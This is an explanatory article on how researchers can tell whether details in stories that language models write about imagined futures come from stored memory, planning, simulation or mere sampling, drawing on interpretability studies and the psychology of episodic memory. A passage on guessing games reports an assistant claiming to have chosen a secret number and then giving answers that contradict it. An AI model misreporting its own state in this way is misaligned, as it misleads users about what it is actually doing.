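# Imagined futures written by language models: how to tell stored memory, planning and simulation from mere sampling

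## How a language model writes about a future life, and four ways to explain it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it can then estimate which words are likely to follow any passage. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests. When a user asks one to describe a life some decades ahead, it usually writes a short, coherent story with a place, a few people and some objects.

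It is hard to establish where the details of such a story come from, because different processes can produce the same sentence. An object in the last paragraph might come from a novel in the training data. The model might have planned it several sentences before the word appeared, or derived it from a representation of the situation. Or the model might have arrived at the object only by sampling one word after another.

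In this invented example, a user asks a model to describe its life in twenty years. In sentence 2 of the answer, the narrator lives on an island, and in sentence 12, the narrator gives a blue boat to a neighbour's daughter. All numbers attached to this story are also invented.

The example stands for requests about three kinds of future: the model's own, the user's and a fictional character's. A language model has no home and will not own a boat, so no fact about its life could have supplied the island, but its training text is full of people and fictional machines describing their own lives. When the story is about the user, the conversation may contain real facts, such as a remark about sailing lessons, and the user may take the result as a forecast. A story about a fictional character has no facts to get wrong, and published novels offer plenty of material for it. The model produces the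 text in the same way in all three cases, but the possible sources of a detail differ, and so does how much it matters if a reader guesses the source wrong.

### From the prompt to the story

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the user's request into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list for every token from that token's current list and those of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, so a text of a hundred tokens produces 2,600 hidden states. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

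Ordinary code called the sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure. The prefix is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The weights, the numbers that govern the computation, come from training and stay fixed while the model writes. Every user of the model shares the same weights.

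A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the most likely one. The sampler divides each score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose that after "gave her the blue" the model assigns 50% to "boat" and 25% each to "bicycle" and "lantern". At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, "boat" rises to two thirds and the others fall to one sixth each, while at 2 the split is about 41%, 29% and 29%. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same story every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between runs. Outsiders cannot always choose the temperature. Recent Claude models reject any value other than the default, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation.

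The probability of the whole story is the product of the single draws. If the story consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, and the upright bar means "given", the chain rule of probability says:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a whole story is always tiny. If a story has 250 tokens and each had a probability of one half, the story had a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁷⁵. Two runs will therefore almost never match word for word, even when both end with a boat. The probability of a detail is more useful. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that contain the detail, and it changes as the text grows. The gift of a boat might have a probability of 2% before the first word, 15% once an island appears in sentence 2, and 60% by the end of sentence 11. If the model and the sampler's settings are fixed, only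 a new token can change this probability.

Nothing else accumulates between turns of a conversation either. OpenAI's developer documentation calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier messages with the new one or has OpenAI's servers do so. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the text in view as a working memory, distinct from the training data. This text includes the developer's instructions, all the messages and the results of any tools, and can run to a million tokens on the larger models. If the user asks an hour later what colour the boat was, the model answers by reading the story again.

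Serving software caches some intermediate results to avoid computing them twice. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, concluded that this cache could not serve as a hiding place. Its contents are fully determined by the tokens and the weights, and randomness enters only through the token that the sampler emits.

### Why hidden states cannot hold a private choice

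Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a standard transformer of this kind each token's computation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at token t is therefore a function of the first t tokens and the weights:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ; weights)

Now stop the island story after sentence 6 and let a hundred copies of the model finish it from there. Say that forty of them give away a boat and sixty do not. At the end of sentence 6 all hundred copies have the same hidden states, because they have processed the same text. Whatever separates the forty from the sixty happens later, in the draws. A researcher who inspected the hidden states at sentence 6 could at best report a 40% chance of a boat. For any later detail D:

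P(D | prefix, hₜ) = P(D | prefix)

In other words, once the prefix is known, the hidden states add no information about the ending.

Hidden states do not lose any information about the prefix either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under ordinary training conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the hidden states of a single layer. The text and the hidden states therefore contain the same information, but it may be much easier to extract from one than from the other. Researchers examine hidden states because a forecast that would take heavy computation to extract from the words can be present there in a form that a simple classifier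 can read.

Saying that the model planned the boat is therefore a claim about how it computes the continuation, not about an extra fact inside the machine that the prefix and the weights leave open. Fleuret (2025) makes the same point in *The Free Transformer* with the example of a model trained on clearly positive and clearly negative film reviews. The model's only decisions are which tokens to produce, so it never explicitly decides to write a negative review. It produces some words that make one kind of review more probable than the other, and the words after them are consistent with that kind.

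Fleuret's other illustration uses a hidden coin that shows 0 or 1. Each symbol in a sequence copies the coin, with a one in ten chance of error. A program that can flip the coin first then writes the matching symbol 90% of the time. A program that only writes symbols starts at even odds. If its first symbol is a 1, the probability of another 1 rises to 82%, and after two 1s it is 89%. The chain rule guarantees that both programs can produce exactly the same distribution of sequences. In the program without a coin, the first symbol or two take the coin's place in determining which symbols are likely to follow. The word "island" in sentence 2 may well have the same effect on the maritime details that come after it.

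Fleuret points out that the program without a coin has to keep inferring from its own output what kind of sequence it is writing, which takes more computation, and that a few stray symbols can make it go wrong.

Guessing games show this limitation clearly because they require the player to keep a secret. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved that a model confined to the public conversation cannot both keep a word secret and answer consistently with it. If two words fit everything said so far and a guess requires a different answer for each, the model's distribution over replies is the same whichever word it "has in mind", so it cannot be reliably right for both.

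Kocakir and Ugurdag tried a similar game on ChatGPT's voice mode, with a five-digit number as the secret. In all five games, the assistant claimed to have picked a number, then contradicted its own answers between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only 73685 fit its earlier answers, but when the experimenters guessed that number, the assistant told them that only two digits were right. Five games on one account are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an assistant's claim to have chosen something does not prove that it did.

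Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulation matters more for stories than the games do. They programmed a host that never picks a number and answers each guess as though it had just drawn one from those still possible. This host never contradicts itself, and its games last 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with a host that has a real secret, so a player could not tell the two apart from how the games turn out. Even perfect consistency is therefore weak evidence of an early commitment. We would expect a good model to write a boat that suits an island mentioned ten sentences earlier, even if it had committed to nothing beyond the words it had written. Consistency is also easier in a story than in a game, because nothing is kept secret and every draw after "island" is written depends on that word.

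### Where a choice can be hidden after all

A model's prefix often contains text that the user doesn't see. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning could contain a line such as "end with the boat going to the girl next door". The boat would then be in the prefix long before sentence 12, and the user would have no sign of it. For Claude models, Anthropic returns either a summary of this reasoning, written by another model, or nothing; no setting returns the raw text. Developers cannot switch the reasoning off on several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

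Systems differ in whether they keep the reasoning after a turn ends. Anthropic keeps it in context by default on newer models and removes it on older ones, and OpenAI lets developers carry it across turns on models that support this. A plan for the boat could therefore still be available in a later turn on one system but not on another.

With tools, a model can also write to a private file or call a random-number generator and get back text that never appears in the chat. When Baldelli and colleagues gave their agents a private working memory, the agents became able to play consistently. ChatGPT's memory feature similarly stores facts about a user for later conversations, so a boat in today's story may come from a chat last month.

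These features don't change the argument about hidden states. Reasoning, tool results and saved notes all reach the model as tokens, so they are part of the prefix, though an outside tester may be unable to read them. A real exception needs a different architecture, such as Fleuret's Free Transformer, which injects random values into its middle layer during generation. Its hidden states then hold choices that the tokens only partly reveal.

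Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, got some of the same benefit without changing the architecture. They trained models with a random string in front of each example, so that the prefix supplied the randomness. On their small artificial tasks, the models then produced varied and original outputs even when the sampler always took the top token. If a model trained this way describes different boats under different random strings, that isn't evidence of anything private, because the tester can read the strings.

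A researcher needs every token the model processed to know the exact prefix, which in practice usually means using a model with downloadable weights and switching its reasoning off. Recent Claude models also reject prefilled answers, so an outsider cannot supply the first eleven sentences as the start of the model's own reply and ask for the twelfth.

### Four explanations

An explanation of the boat is useful only if some result would count against it. Stored memory means that content is in the story because of a particular earlier text or record, whether in the training data, the conversation or saved user data, and would not have appeared without it. The general knowledge that islanders in fiction tend to own boats doesn't count, because it is spread over countless texts and any explanation can use it. If a thorough search finds no such text or record, that counts against stored memory.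 If the search finds one but the boat still appears after it is removed, the explanation has failed.

Latent planning means that a model internally represents later content, and that this representation both causes the content to appear and shapes the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both effects. For the model to have planned the boat, a hidden state early in the story would have to represent it, cause it to appear in sentence 12, and influence the sentences before that, for instance by leading the model to introduce a neighbour who has a daughter. If a researcher suppresses that representation and the earlier sentences stay the same, the model did not plan the boat in this sense, even if the boat disappears.

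In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call the alternative to planning improvisation, in which the representation of a word takes effect only at the position just before the word. They classify a case as "can't say" if the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt, or if their intervention turned the output into nonsense. The word "boat" would fall into this category if the user had asked for "a story with a boat in it".

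In forward simulation, a model derives later events from earlier ones, using a representation it maintains of the situation and how it changes. For example, the narrator lives on an island and needs a boat. Twenty years later, the narrator is too old to sail and the child next door has grown up, so the boat passes to the child. If the model works this way, editing a fact should change whatever depends on that fact and nothing else. If a researcher moves the narrator to a dry mountain valley and the boat still appears in sentence 12, with no lake anywhere in the text, then the model was not simulating, or its simulation did not include what boats are for.

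On the last account, mere sampling, the model neither retrieved nor prepared the boat, which arose only as the sampler drew each token in turn. The word is still not random, because an island in the prefix makes boats likely, and a good model's probabilities reflect a great deal of knowledge about who owns what and where. This account is hard to test because it is a negative claim. One solid finding of memory, planning or simulation refutes it for that detail, but failing to find any of them only makes it more plausible, since better instruments might detect what earlier ones missed.

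More than one of these explanations can also be true of the same story. A language model samples every story it writes, including one that copies a novel or follows a plan, so "mere sampling" is an alternative to the other explanations only because "mere" rules them out. A plan may come from a remembered plot, and a simulation may be built from memories, much as many psychologists think people assemble imagined futures from remembered episodes.

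It makes more sense to ask whether a single detail was remembered than whether a whole story was, because the details of one story can have different sources. In a story about the user, the island could come from a saved note about holidays in the Hebrides, the gift to a younger person from a stock ending, and the colour blue from random sampling alone.

### What researchers mean by "planning"

Published claims about whether language models plan often use "plan" in different senses. In the weakest sense, a model plans if researchers can read later content from its hidden states. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared Llama 2 7B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. A simple classifier could predict the next few tokens more accurately from the model's hidden states after this training, and the paper refers to "a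 kind of implicit blueprint". It also offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that the model writes more predictable text after the training.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked this question about stories. Using the hidden states of four open models, they predicted the types of upcoming events better than base rates for at least four events ahead. They beat their main text-only predictors only for the next event. Hidden states contain no information that is absent from the preceding text, so this advantage must come from making the information easier to extract, which is how the researchers interpret it.

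Hanna and Ameisen object to calling this planning. Anyone can decode the future output of a model that always writes the same token, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but neither model has to plan. Similarly, in the island story at temperature zero, the prompt and the weights determine that the boat will appear before the model writes the first word, but the model may compute nothing about boats until sentence 12. By their standard, a model plans only if an internal state causally affects both the later content and the path towards it. Latent planning, as defined above, meets this standard.

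Some studies fall between decodability and that causal standard. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates "pre-caching", where a model prepares information for later tokens, from "breadcrumbs", where information that serves the current token happens to be useful later. Models pre-cached on an artificial task that they could not solve otherwise. Small models trained on ordinary language pre-cached very little, though the results suggested that larger ones do it more. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly the computation before the output is related to later tokens. The relation faded after the first few tokens in sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively strong further out when the model had to find a path. A story has stretches of both kinds, since continuing "gave her the blue" mostly requires a suitable noun,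 while a gift that resolves the plot must also fit the rest of the story.

In its most demanding sense, planning means searching over alternatives. For Nagarajan and colleagues, a creative leap requires several random decisions that fit together, made before the output begins. Their example is a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer needs it first to choose spies and shoes. A standard transformer cannot privately settle on one punchline at the outset, so it has to spread its first probabilities over all the puns it might still write, which they consider a heavy computational burden. They conjecture that a random string in the prefix helps because it lets the model work from a single leap. A model can also use hidden reasoning to write down five endings and pick one, which is planning in the full sense, done in text rather than in the activations.

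### Predictions for the blue boat

The table gives the result that would favour each explanation. Repetition means running the same prompt many times, and a source search covers the training data, the conversation and saved notes. The edited fact changes the island in sentence 2 to a dry mountain valley. The altered hidden states are early in the story, well before the word "boat". The results in the table are tendencies, because a common association can make the boat recur even when the model is merely sampling, and a model may recall a rare source only occasionally.

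| Explanation | Repetition | Source search | Edited facts | Altered hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The same boat recurs, often in similar words | A particular text or record contains the boat | The boat tends to stay, even where it no longer fits | Blocking recall of the source removes the boat |
| Latent planning | The boat recurs in runs that continue from a point where the plan is active | No particular source is necessary | The boat and the sentences preparing for it change together | Suppressing an early "boat" state changes both the boat and the lead-up |
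| Forward simulation | Gifts that suit an islander recur; the object may vary | General facts about island life, no single source | The boat goes, and so do other things that depend on the sea | Changing the represented place changes the boat and other island details |
| Mere sampling | The object varies among things that fit the nearby words | Only common phrases | The boat becomes rarer, but remoter consequences do not follow reliably | No early state specific to the boat has an effect |

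## What the wording of a story can and cannot show

A reader of the island story will probably infer from the blue boat that the author remembered such a scene or thought it through, because the detail is specific and the gift makes sense on an island. This inference has some basis with human authors, because people build imagined futures partly out of memories. But the psychologists who established this had evidence beyond the wording. They knew something about the author, such as a brain injury, or controlled the material the author had to work with.

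### How people imagine events that have not happened

Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, such as one rainy ferry crossing. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that ferries carry cars. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines episodic future thinking as the capacity to imagine specific events that one may experience in the future. In 2007 Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people imagine such events by retrieving and recombining details of past ones, an idea they called the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. Someone picturing a retirement party might combine a colleague's laugh, a restaurant from a holiday and a speech from a wedding.

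If this is right, people who lose their episodic memory should also have trouble imagining their future. *Episodic Simulation of Future Events*, by Schacter, Addis and Buckner, reviews several patients who fit this prediction. One, K.C., could not remember any specific episode from his past. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he might do the next day, K.C. described his state of mind as "blank". But K.C. had extensive brain damage, so his memory loss may not fully explain his difficulty imagining the future.

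Another patient, D.B., had become amnesic after a cardiac arrest and did badly on questions about both his past and his future. Asked whom he would see that evening, he said he was going to visit his mother, who had died nearly two decades earlier. This is confabulation, a fluent and confident account that fills a gap with invented content but isn't meant to deceive. Nothing in the wording of his answer shows that it was invented, so the researchers needed information from D.B.'s family to judge it.

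A 2007 study by Demis Hassabis and colleagues links the problem more closely to the hippocampus, which is central to memory. They asked five amnesic patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Four of the five gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people did, mostly isolated fragments that did not form a connected place. The fifth, who did as well as the healthy group, had some surviving hippocampal tissue. The instructions did not mention the future, so the four may have lost a general ability to construct scenes.

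### Counting specific details

Researchers need a finer measure to study how people without brain injury imagine the future. One is the Autobiographical Interview, in which a person describes an event for several minutes and scorers classify each detail in the transcript as internal or external. Internal details belong to the central event and include its people, places and objects. External details are everything else, such as repetitions, background knowledge and comments on one's own memory.

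Suppose sentence 12 of the island story reads, "On Sunday I gave the blue boat to my neighbour's daughter, as islanders do when they get too old to sail." A scorer might count the day, the gift, the colour, the boat and the girl as five internal details, and the remark about islanders as an external one.

Addis, Alana Wong and Schacter used this method in 2008 to compare young and older adults, who described past and future events in response to randomly chosen cue words. The older adults gave fewer internal details for both past and future events, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Lack of Imagination in Older Adults Linked to Declining Memory* reports. They also gave more external details. Addis and her colleagues attributed the matching pattern to a decline in episodic memory.

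Older people might just tell stories differently, though. Szpunar and Schacter, in *Memory and Future Imagining*, describe a test of this objection in which young and older adults also described pictures in front of them. The older adults again gave fewer internal and more external details, although the task required no memory of their lives. Narrative style therefore explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because older adults still showed a deficit in remembered and imagined events after the researchers took the picture descriptions into account.

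Training studies also support the link with memory. Researchers gave people brief practice in recalling the specifics of a video, then asked them to remember events, imagine events and describe pictures. The practice increased the internal details in memories and imagined futures but had no effect on the picture descriptions. In people, then, rich descriptions of the future draw partly on episodic memory, but researchers needed a control task and an experimental manipulation to show this.

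Even so, a high count does not show whether a particular scene is new. Szpunar and Schacter point out that a person given an open cue, such as the word "apple", may be recasting an old memory as a future event. To rule this out, Addis and colleagues developed a recombination procedure. Participants first list memories, each with its own person, place and object. The researchers then shuffle these details and ask for a future event that combines, for example, the person from one memory, the place from another and the object from a third. The researchers know the combination is new because they made it.

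The procedure also showed that people can lose track of where their own scenes came from. After imagining events built from shuffled details, participants were more likely to believe that such events had happened than after judging how pleasant the details were.

### Kinds of future thinking and theories of memory

Szpunar and Schacter distinguish four kinds of thinking about the future. Simulation means imagining the scene on the pier where the boat changes hands. Prediction means estimating how likely one is to live on an island. Forming an intention means deciding to move there, and planning means working out the steps, such as saving money and learning to sail. Each kind can concern a specific event or a general state of affairs.

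Words like "plan" and "prepare" in a story describe what a character does. Latent planning and forward simulation, as defined earlier, describe how a model produces the text, and either kind of planning can occur without the other. A model could write about a narrator who spends twenty years preparing to move to an island without having prepared any of those sentences in advance. It could also plan a final line about someone who never plans anything.

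Philosophers disagree about what makes a mental scene a memory. In *Remembering* (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher defended the causal theory, which holds that a person remembers an event only if they experienced it, now represent it accurately enough, and do so because the experience left a trace that helps to produce the representation. In their best-known example, a painter sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard, and his parents recognise a scene that he saw once as a child. He was remembering, though he believed he was inventing, if a trace of that experience helped to produce the painting, but not if the likeness was a coincidence, even if the painting would be identical in both cases.

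Taken literally, the causal theory implies that a language model cannot remember living on an island, because it has never lived on one. A looser version could replace the experience with a training text. For sentence 12 to count as a memory of a novel containing a blue boat, the novel would have to leave a trace in the weights, and that trace would have to help produce the sentence. This requirement is close to the definition of stored memory given earlier.

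Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory holds that remembering does not require a memory trace. It defines remembering as imagining an event from one's personal past with a system that constructs such events reliably. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links this view to the overlap between the brain regions that support remembering and those that support imagining the future. Applied to a model, the theory would shift attention from where the boat came from to the process that produced it, including how often that process gets things right. A tester could check a story about the user against the user's real life, but this would test the story's facts rather than its style.

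### Sequentiality: measuring how a story flows

In *Quantifying the narrative flow of imagined versus autobiographical stories*, Sap, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) used a language model to try to infer from a story's wording how it was produced. They expected invented stories to follow the usual course of events, so that each sentence leads predictably to the next, and remembered stories to include details that the preceding sentences do not predict.

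The study used 6,854 short, diary-like stories written by paid online workers. One group wrote about a memorable event from their recent past and summarised it in two or three sentences. Other workers received one of these summaries and invented a story to fit it. Three to six months later, members of the first group received their own summaries and retold their stories.

The measure, sequentiality, compares two probabilities for each sentence. The first is its probability given only the topic, for which the researchers used the summary. The second is its probability given the topic and the preceding sentences. For sentence sᵢ, with topic T and h preceding sentences, the formula is:

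c(sᵢ, h) = −(1 / |sᵢ|) × [log p(sᵢ | T) − log p(sᵢ | T, sᵢ₋ₕ, …, sᵢ₋₁)]

|sᵢ| is the length of the sentence, and dividing by it keeps long sentences from dominating the score. A story's score is the average over its sentences. It is high when the preceding sentences make the next one much easier to predict than the topic alone does. Sap and colleagues took the probabilities from GPT-3 and varied how much of the preceding story the model saw, from one sentence to all of it.

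Suppose, with invented numbers, that sentence 12 has ten tokens and the summary is "The narrator describes life in twenty years". When the scoring model is given only this summary, the natural logarithm of the sentence's probability is −40. When it is also given sentences 1 to 11, the log probability rises to −25. The sequentiality is −(1/10) × (−40 + 25) = 1.5, so the earlier sentences make each token about e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely on average.

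Sequentiality was highest in imagined stories, lowest in freshly recalled ones, and in between in retold ones. Sap and colleagues suggest that as memories age, people rely less on the episode itself and more on general knowledge of how such events go. Recalled stories also referred to more concrete events that had taken place. In a subset of 240 stories, readers marked a larger number of minor events in the autobiographical ones, though not of major events. One worker, recalling an encounter with a hummingbird, mentioned feeling low because friends had been busy and work was slow, which someone inventing the encounter would have little reason to include.

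### Why the sequentiality result shrank

A weakness of the formula is that a sentence's score can change when the summary changes, even if the story stays the same. If we replace the summary with "An ageing islander gives a boat to the girl next door", the boat becomes easy to predict from the topic alone. With invented logarithms of −28 for the topic and −24 for the topic plus the earlier sentences, the score for sentence 12 falls from 1.5 to 0.4.

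Something similar happened in the original data. The people who remembered the events also wrote the summaries, so the summaries fit their own stories better than the stories that strangers invented from them. *From Stories to Statistics* (Sunny, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 2,395 matched pairs with newer models. With Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the average log probability per token given only the topic was −3.12 for recalled stories and −3.39 for imagined ones. With the preceding sentences added, the figures were −2.46 and −2.48. Subtracting the topic-only figures from these gives sequentiality scores of about 0.66 for recalled stories and 0.90 for imagined ones, and nearly all of the gap comes from the topic-only figures.

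Sunny and colleagues then had another model, Mistral 7B, write new summaries from different stories. The table shows how this changed the difference between imagined and recalled stories. The effect size is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive number means imagined stories scored higher.

| Who wrote the summary, and from which story | Effect size |
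|---|---|
| The person who remembered the event, from the recalled story | 0.57 |
| Mistral, from the recalled story | 0.37 |
| Mistral, from the imagined story | −0.10 |
| Mistral, from either story at random | 0.13 |

With random summaries, the two kinds of story did not differ in how well their preceding sentences predicted the next one. Sunny and colleagues also found no difference in sequentiality between autobiographies and biographies of the same people, using 4,175 matched pairs of paragraphs, although editors and ghostwriters may have removed traces of memory from the published books. Stories that Mistral wrote to flow well scored lower on sequentiality than stories it wrote to flow badly. The researchers suggest dropping the topic comparison and measuring only how predictable each sentence is in context.

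Published fiction does differ from writing about real events on that simpler measure. Piper, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) also found in *Fiction Flows* that the original contrast shrank substantially when they changed the specification, but fiction kept an advantage when they used context alone. Standard measures of coherence did not account for this advantage. Fiction as a genre may therefore have a recognisable flow of its own. A language model trained on novels can learn that flow without going through whatever process led the novelists to it.

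### Vividness ratings from people and models

Psychologists also ask people directly how vivid their mental images are. Ranjan and Odegaard (2025, *Offline World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents*) gave standard questionnaires of this kind to six variants of the open models Gemma 3 and Llama and compared the answers with those of people in Florida, Poland and London. One questionnaire has 32 items, such as imagining a rainbow at sunrise, each rated from 1 to 5, for a total score between 32 and 160.

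Each model answered as 200 invented personas under five conditions. Four conditions described the persona's imagination, from no mental imagery to extremely vivid imagery, and the fifth gave no description. The average total was 43.2 for personas without imagery and 141.3 for those with extremely vivid imagery. With no description, the average was 114.6, slightly more than the 107.8 for personas with typical imagery. The ratings followed the description, so a high rating is poor evidence that anything in the model resembles a vivid image.

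Ranjan and Odegaard were more interested in how the ratings for different scenes were related. They drew a network for each group, linking two scenes if their ratings tended to vary together after accounting for the other ratings. They then compared which scenes were most strongly connected in each network. The median correlation was 0.66 between human groups and 0.13 between models and people. Some of the human groups overlapped, which raises the first figure, but the correlation between the separate Florida and Polish groups was still about 0.6. Human networks also divided into four to six clusters of related scenes, whereas five of the six models produced a single cluster when they rated each scene in a separate conversation.

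The researchers attribute the gap to the models' lack of bodily experience, but the set-up may account for some of it. A model that rates each scene separately has only the persona and the imagery description to connect its answers, and a strong common instruction could easily pull all the ratings into one cluster. Letting the models see their earlier answers produced more clusters in some cases, though the match with people remained weaker than the match between people. The study compares patterns of answers to a questionnaire and did not examine how a model writes a story, so a rating of 5 for the blue boat would not explain how the model came to include the boat.

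### Applying the measures to a model's story

Researchers developed these measures by comparing writers whose circumstances they knew, such as people with and without amnesia, or people who had lived through an event and people who had only read a summary of it. A model's account of its own future has no remembered counterpart to compare it with, so a score for the island story cannot be calibrated.

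The model has also learned from memoirs and novels, so it can imitate the stray details of a recollection as readily as the smooth plot of an invented story. If the user asks for more sensory detail, sentence 12 might mention peeling paint and the smell of diesel, and its internal details might rise from five to nine (again, invented figures). When people give more internal details after practice in recalling a video, the increase is a sign that episodic memory contributes, but in a model it may only mean that the user asked for more detail.

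Cornell, Jin and Zhang (2024), in *The Role of Episodic Memory in Storytelling*, tested how far examples could change a model's style. They gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, 2,572 summaries from Sap and colleagues' collection. Its stories were more sequential than the stories people recalled. When the prompt also contained 40 stories that people had imagined, the sequentiality of the model's stories fell to about the level of people's imagined stories. Including 40 recalled stories also lowered it, but not to the level of people's recalled stories.

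Cornell and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that the model lacks episodic detail. They may be right, but the bias that Sunny and colleagues identified could also produce the gap, because GPT-3.5 worked from summaries that the rememberers had written. The experiment does show that examples in the prompt can shift the score without giving the model a past.

The same study found that GPT-3.5 used more positive, active and forceful words than people did, and that giving it human examples increased the difference. Wording can therefore help identify a model as the author, at least for GPT-3.5. But knowing that a model wrote the story doesn't rule out any of the four explanations of the boat.

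If the same language model writes and scores a story, the context part of the measure recovers the probabilities from which the sampler drew the tokens. Lowering the temperature will usually make the story look more predictable, whether or not its contents came from a particular source such as a novel. Using a different model as the scorer avoids this, but the score then depends partly on how similar the two models are. Cornell and colleagues found a small difference between GPT-3.5's stories and people's imagined ones when they used GPT-3 as the scorer, but not when they used GPT-2 or Llama 2.

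A high context score for the blue boat would mean that sentences 1 to 11 make the gift easy to predict. This could happen if the model copied the plot from a novel, planned the ending, simulated life on the island or drew a run of likely tokens. A low score would not show which process produced the gift either, since a model can recall an odd detail from a rare text, plan a surprise or draw an unlikely word by chance.

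## Repeating the generation to see which details are fixed

A single story doesn't show what else the model might have written for the same request. The simplest way to find out is to repeat the request many times and count how many of the stories include the boat. This test needs no access to the model's internals and takes little compute for short stories, so it makes sense to run it first.

### Running the test

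The tester first records everything that affects the model's probabilities: the exact model version, the user's prompt, the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede it), the temperature and any other sampler settings. The tester then generates each story in a new conversation with saved memory switched off. Kocakir and Ugurdag left ChatGPT's memory on during their number games and list this as a limitation, because earlier games could have influenced later ones.

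The tester also decides in advance what counts as the same detail. "A blue boat goes to the neighbour's daughter" will occur less often than "the narrator gives away a boat", so a tester who chooses between these descriptions after reading the stories can make the detail look rare or common. Here a story counts if the narrator gives away a boat of any colour.

The model then writes 100 stories from the prompt alone. Next, the tester cuts the original story after sentence 6, has the model finish it 100 times, and does the same from a cut after sentence 11. The second step needs a model that will continue a partly written answer. The counts below are invented and replace the earlier illustrative percentages.

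| Starting point | Stories in which the narrator gives away a boat | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 4 of 100 | 2.0 points |
| After sentence 6 | 30 of 100 | 4.6 points |
| After sentence 11 | 90 of 100 | 3.0 points |

The standard error estimates how far a measured share typically strays from the true probability through the luck of the draws. For a share p in n stories:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

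With boats in 30 of 100 stories, this gives √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046. The first two rows differ by 26 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. The formula works poorly near 0% and 100%. For boats in 4 of 100 stories, the Wilson interval is more reliable, and it gives a 95% confidence range of about 1.6% to 9.8% for the true rate.

### Why the boat's rate had to rise

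The climb from 4% to 90% doesn't by itself show a plan taking shape. The tester chose this story because it contains a boat, so the rate had to reach 100% by the end of sentence 12, whatever process produced the story. In a story without a boat, the rate has to fall to zero.

The fresh runs also limit what the other openings can do. If we average over all the openings the model might write, weighting each by its probability, the chance of a boat after six sentences must equal the chance at the start:

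P(boat | prompt) = Σ P(opening | prompt) × P(boat | prompt, opening)

If the true starting rate is 4% and a tenth of openings have a rate of 30%, as this one does, the other openings must average about 1.1%. The tester has learned that this story's first six sentences make a boat unusually likely, which would be true whether the model had a plan or was merely sampling.

The point where the rate rises is more informative. Suppose extra cuts produce the boat in 31 of 100 continuations after sentence 8 and 88 of 100 after sentence 9, which reads, "The boat shed needed a new roof, and I no longer had the knees for it." The text alone is enough to explain that jump. If the jump instead followed a sentence that only introduced the neighbour's daughter, that would be a good place to use the internal methods described later to look for a plan. The jump would still not prove there was one, because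 stories often introduce a child next door shortly before someone gives the child something.

A boat appears in only 30 of 100 branches, which rules out the claim that this detail was already fixed by the end of sentence 6. The hidden states at that point depend only on the prefix, so they are the same in every branch.

### Forking points in published work

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) branched at every token of a response in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They first had GPT-3.5 write one response, which they call the base path. At each position, they took every token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 continuations from it. They used a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation, then weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. For each possible answer, they could then plot how its probability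 changed along the base path. Analysing one base path took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars, so they analysed only 30 examples for each of seven tasks.

Some curves stayed nearly flat and then jumped at a single "forking token". In a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia". After that, almost all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Other forks were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

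Their statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of examples of a letter-joining task, 43% of multiple-choice knowledge questions and 7% of stories. The low figure for stories may be partly due to the task, because the prompt supplied the first sentence and two possible endings, and the model had to use one of them. If one ending suited the opening much better, the curve would have been flat from the start. An open request to describe a life in twenty years allows far more outcomes.

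Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a response was to reach its end without the sampler picking an alternative token that would substantially change the outcome. For stories, the average was 27%. An ending can therefore look settled along the path the model took and still depend on the sampler not having picked a different token at several earlier points.

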